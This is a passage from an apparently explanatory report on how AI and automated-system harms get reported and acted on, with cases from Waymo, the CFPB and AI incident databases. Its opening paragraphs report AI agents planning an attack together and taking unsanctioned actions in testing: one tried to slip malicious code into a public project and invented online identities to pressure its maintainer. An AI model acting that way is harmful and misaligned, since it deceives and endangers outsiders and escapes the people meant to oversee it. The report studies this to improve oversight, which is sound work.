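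But their access was limited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the three worked there for six days in total. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July, although the Institute for Security and Technology reports that, by OpenAI's own account, its agents were already planning the attack together in early May. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR acknowledged that it was answering particular questions and had not fully investigated the causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious.

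An evaluator can also miss what is happening in its own tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents during its cybersecurity testing, 15 by a Claude Mythos 5 agent and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the attempt and refused the code.

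The UK institute had expert staff and controlled the test, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time. A volunteer or programmer who reviews code for a public project had to stop the attack. The UK institute found no evidence of harm and published the most detailed account of any of the summer's incidents. Still, an evaluator that runs agents on the open internet can harm outsiders just as a developer can, and it needs to notify them as quickly as a developer should.

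Employees can report things that neither logs nor a short visit would reveal, such as a manager's decision to narrow a review or leave a monitor switched off. They may also be the only people who know how a company uses a model internally. The EU's whistleblower tool lets them report anonymously, and California's reporting form includes a question for developers about whether an incident involved internal use. But employees can report only what they or their colleagues have noticed. Anthropic says it did not discover the Philadelphia tip until 28 September, so probably nobody at the company could have reported it during the first 72 days.

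## Acting on a warning and measuring whether the channel works

People who can act on a warning often have reasons to wait, such as incomplete evidence, the cost of a repair, or the product's popularity. OpenAI weighed its testers' unease about the sycophantic update against good test results, and launched it. A reporting office can make such decisions easier by settling, before any reports arrive, what evidence will lead to what action.

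### Fixing the condition in advance

Suppose a developer receives 12 reports of a dangerous fault in a month. If it had already set a limit of ten, it would now have to act. But if it sets the limit after counting the reports, when the repair would delay a new product, it can easily persuade itself that 15 is sensible. A campaign group might be tempted to lower the limit instead.

Deciding early also matters statistically, because the betting test limits false alarms only if the office chooses what to watch without knowing what the reports will show. Someone who searches a large set of reports for the most striking pattern, then tests that pattern on the same reports, will usually get a positive result, even if the pattern is due to chance.

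A useful condition names the harm, the amount of evidence, the person who must act and the deadline. A hospital with an AI scribe might adopt this invented rule:

> If doctors correct three or more wrong doses in a week, the head of pharmacy turns off the scribe's medication section within a day and sends the corrections to the developer. The section stays off until 500 test notes in a row contain no wrong dose.

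The second sentence protects the decision from doctors and managers who want the feature back. Even 500 clean notes wouldn't prove that the fault was gone, because a scribe that got a dose wrong in one of every 170 notes on average would still produce 500 clean notes about 5% of the time.

Actions that take little effort and are easy to reverse need less evidence than more burdensome ones. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into driverless taxis after one drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA (2025) reasoned that the operator's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably happened already. One incident and the mileage figure were enough to justify an inquiry, but they would not have justified taking the cars off the road.

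The office also needs a rule for harms that nobody listed. For example, any employee who thinks several reports describe a new kind of harm could have the right to a written decision within a week.

### What each organisation can do

| Organisation | Immediate actions | Later actions | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Restore an earlier version, block certain answers, warn users | Retrain the model, add a test for the fault, publish an account of it | May prefer to ignore or hide the problem |
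| Client organisation, such as a hospital | Switch the product off, tell staff when not to use it | Press for a repair, change supplier | Can't repair the model |
| Regulator | Demand information, warn the public | Order a recall, impose a fine, write new rules | Needs legal powers and the will to use them |
| Outside group | Publish the evidence, contact other victims | Bring or support a lawsuit, campaign for a law, repeat the test | Can't compel anyone, and may run out of money |

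Outside groups often can't tell whether a company has acted on their warnings. Dai and colleagues describe a 2021 Mozilla study of YouTube, which found that the site's algorithm was disproportionately responsible for videos that people regretted watching, and that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm. Instacart's promise to end its price tests is easier to check, but someone has to pay for a second outside study, and many outside audits depend on foundation grants. UberCheats, a browser extension once praised as a way to audit Uber, no longer exists.

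### Six million complaints, one at a time

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent 90% of them to the companies concerned, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Companies closed about 5.4 million with an explanation or some form of relief. An explanation can be a letter telling the customer that the company did nothing wrong, so this figure measures how many complaints got a reply more than how many were resolved.

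Resolving complaints one by one can leave their cause unfixed. Suppose a lender's software charges 50,000 customers a fee they don't owe, and 500 of them complain. If the lender refunds those 500 within a week, its complaints record will look excellent, but the other 49,500 still won't have their money back. An official who read the 500 complaints together could look for the fault and order refunds for everyone.

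Dai and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, insights from the database have not triggered enforcement or legislation. That is probably too strong. CFPB's *The Bureau's Enforcement Work* lists consumer complaints among the sources it uses to decide what to investigate. CFPB's *Four million complaints* describes its work on new credit reporting rules as one way it was using the growing number of complaints about credit reporting. But neither page names a case in which officials spotted a pattern in the complaints and took a company to court over it. Dai and colleagues' broader point, that the system is built around individual replies, still holds.

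Journalists have found patterns there too. In ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, a reporter recalls how complaints pointed to a Wisconsin tribe's lending business, which charged some borrowers about 600% a year. A few months after the reporter's story on the business appeared, the tribe settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general. It denied the allegations but agreed to stop lending in the state and forgive Minnesotans' outstanding loans. The article doesn't establish how much the reporting or the complaints contributed to the settlement.

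A pattern is of little use if the agency doesn't want to act on it. *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026), a memo by the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, counts 47 enforcement cases that the bureau has dismissed or terminated under its current leadership and one that it has begun.

On 14 August 2026 the bureau also announced that it would stop publishing complainants' written accounts. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026), its reasons include that the accounts are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative. These criticisms are true, and they are a good reason not to use complaints to estimate how many customers a bank mistreats, but a weaker reason to withhold the accounts from people looking for early warnings, who expect to check what they find.

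### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, found and repaired a fault in its cars within two months, but the cars kept illegally failing to stop for school buses in Texas. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road.

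The Austin school district recorded the violations with cameras on its buses. As FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains, software sends suspicious footage to a contractor, whose staff remove the clips that don't seem to show an offence. The district's police decide on the rest and mail any citation to the vehicle's owner. Nobody on the bus has to notice a violation or complain, and the citation identifies Waymo automatically. No car hit anyone in these incidents, and most reporting channels would never have received such near misses.

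Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 and changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo designs its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes drive on because its software treated it as being in the bus's way.

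| Date | Event | Days since first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's own monitoring picks up a car passing a bus | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its inquiry | 25 |
| 5 November | Waymo begins installing a fix | 44 |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix | 56 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | 79 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into whether the fix worked | 410 |

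By 20 November, Austin ISD had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo, the district's lawyers complained that five had come after the company wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when school buses run. The company refused, according to a district spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

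Violations continued after every car had the new software. Waymo had received 20 citations by 1 December and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had even lent Waymo seven buses for a test in December.

The recalled fault probably did not cause all of the violations. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to it, the last on 14 November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta over a period that began in May 2025, months before the faulty release.

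The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, describes a later case with a different cause in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting how the cars treat priority vehicles could not have prevented this. But the district counts it like any other violation, so somebody has to investigate the cause of each new case before deciding that a repair has failed.

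Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief expresses confidence that the company's cars behave better around school buses than people do, and says human drivers in Austin had been committing over 10,000 violations a year. Comparing that figure with Waymo's 24 violations doesn't show who drives better unless we know how often each group met a stopped bus. FOX 7 Austin reports that about 98% of drivers who receive a citation don't receive another, but one driver meets far fewer buses than a whole fleet does.

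NHTSA's second inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That could be true even if the fix made incidents less frequent, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA kept its first inquiry open for almost a year afterwards. For example, if there had been 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the next 36 school weeks (invented numbers), the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. Outsiders can't work out the real rates because the filing marks the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

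*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has received no citations since March 2026, a period that includes the summer holiday, when few school buses run. If the claim is right, the cars have improved a great deal, but only after months of violations that continued despite a repair the company had tested and declared complete.

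### Judging a channel by its results

The number of reports a channel receives is a poor measure of whether it works. The time between events is more informative, so an office should record the dates when each harm first happened, when someone first reported it, when the office issued a warning, and when somebody changed the system. The Waymo case suggests also recording when the harm actually stopped. The right remedy depends on where the delay occurs. A delay before the first report may mean that people don't notice the harm or can't find the form, while a delay after the warning usually means that the developer is resisting or the repair is difficult.

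The average delay can mislead because it includes only detected harms. Suppose a channel has detected five harms, each after ten days. It then detects a sixth after 700 days. The average delay rises from 10 days to 125, even though finding the sixth harm was the most valuable thing the channel had done. An office should therefore publish each delay, or at least the median and the longest.

Another measure is the share of warnings that investigation confirms. Suppose an office has issued 40 warnings, and investigators have confirmed 10, rejected 18 and not yet resolved 12. The final share could be anywhere from 25% to 55%, so the office should report the unresolved cases separately. A high share can mean that the office waits too long, because an office that warns only when it is certain will be right nearly every time, but many of its warnings will come too late. The investigators also need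 some independence, since a developer that judges warnings about its own product can lower the share by rejecting them.

The most revealing check is to take harms that came to light in some other way, such as through a lawsuit, a newspaper investigation or a test with paired applications, and look for them in the reports that arrived before the news broke. If staff find a cluster of reports that nobody read, as could easily happen in the South Korean backlog, the office needs more staff or better triage. If the reports were filed under the wrong heading, like Allan Brooks's warnings to the authorities about broken encryption, the office needs better categories.

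If there are no reports, the victims probably couldn't recognise the harm, and the office would do better to spend its money on tests, donated records or access to developers' logs than on a simpler reporting form. An office that never checks for this could meet all its targets for speed and accuracy while missing every harm that victims can't recognise.

### Estimating what two channels missed

Two lists of incidents can sometimes be used to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Suppose a complaint line finds 60 incidents involving a medical chatbot, a review by hospitals finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents.

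The complaint line found 12 of the hospitals' 40 incidents, or 30%. If those 40 are typical, it also found about 30% of all incidents. Its 60 incidents are then 30% of the total, which must be about 200. In general,

estimated total = incidents in first channel × incidents in second channel ÷ incidents in both

Here that gives 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200, so the two channels missed about 112. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. A version of this method produced the estimate that VAERS received reports of 47% of the bowel injuries from RotaShield.

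An overlap of 12 is small, so the estimate is sensitive to chance. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to 191, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 120 to 265.

The larger problem is that the method assumes the channels are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is as likely as any other incident to be on the second. The next table keeps the lists at 60 and 40 incidents and changes only the overlap.

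| Incidents in both | Estimated total | When this might happen |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100 | A news story prompts people to report the same incidents to both |
| 12 | 200 | The channels are independent |
| 4 | 600 | People who report to one channel rarely use the other |

If the true total is 200, the first situation makes the estimate much too low and the last makes it much too high. Poor records also inflate the estimate. If staff fail to match four of the 12 shared incidents because dates or product names are missing, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 300.

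Channels can be dependent without influencing each other, because some harms are easier to notice than others. In a set of 1,000 incidents, 100 might be obvious and 900 hard to recognise. If each channel finds half of the obvious incidents and 1% of the others, it finds 59. About 25 incidents appear on both lists, nearly all of them obvious, so the estimated total is 59 × 59 ÷ 25, or about 139. The two channels together have found 93 of the 1,000 incidents, but the operators would believe they had found two-thirds of them.

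The method therefore fails most badly for hidden harms, unless one of the channels doesn't depend on anyone noticing the harm first. If trained reviewers check a random sample of transcripts, every incident has the same chance of being picked. The estimate is sound even if complaints come almost entirely from obvious cases, provided the reviewers can recognise the harm. Outsiders would usually need the developer's help to draw such a sample.

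### Reading a rising total

The CFPB received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to American Banker's *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*. The harm done by American finance probably did not quadruple in those two years. Most of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports, and the CFPB blames that increase on credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that file complaints for people. Its leadership has been sceptical of the complaints, so its explanation deserves some caution. Credit agencies reported correcting or otherwise resolving 2.1 million complaints without payment in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified.

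Totals of AI incidents are just as hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, or about 49 a month. If that rate had doubled a year later, AI might have become more dangerous, but wider use or more press coverage could also explain the rise. Editors might also have had more time, cleared a backlog or begun to accept a new kind of entry. A better classifier or a wider range of newspapers would raise the total of the OECD's automated monitor even if nothing else had changed.

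The entries vary too much to be counted as equal units. Dai and colleagues cite one about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. It describes a police decision rather than a particular software failure, yet it adds one to the total, just as a fatal malfunction would. Dai and colleagues conclude that these collections can support little more than rough counts of news events by type and severity.

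Such counts are still useful. The first entry of a new kind shows that the harm can happen outside a laboratory, if the account is accurate. Repeated entries can show that a fault has persisted after it was supposedly fixed, or has spread to another industry. Sorting incidents by the date they happened would remove the effect of backlogs, and counting each case within bundled entries would make the years easier to compare. Calculating a rate would still require exposure figures.

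Applying the two-channel estimate to these two databases would not solve the problem, because both rely heavily on the press. Both are likely to include incidents that made headlines and miss those no journalist heard about. The result would be closer to an estimate of how many incidents reached the news.
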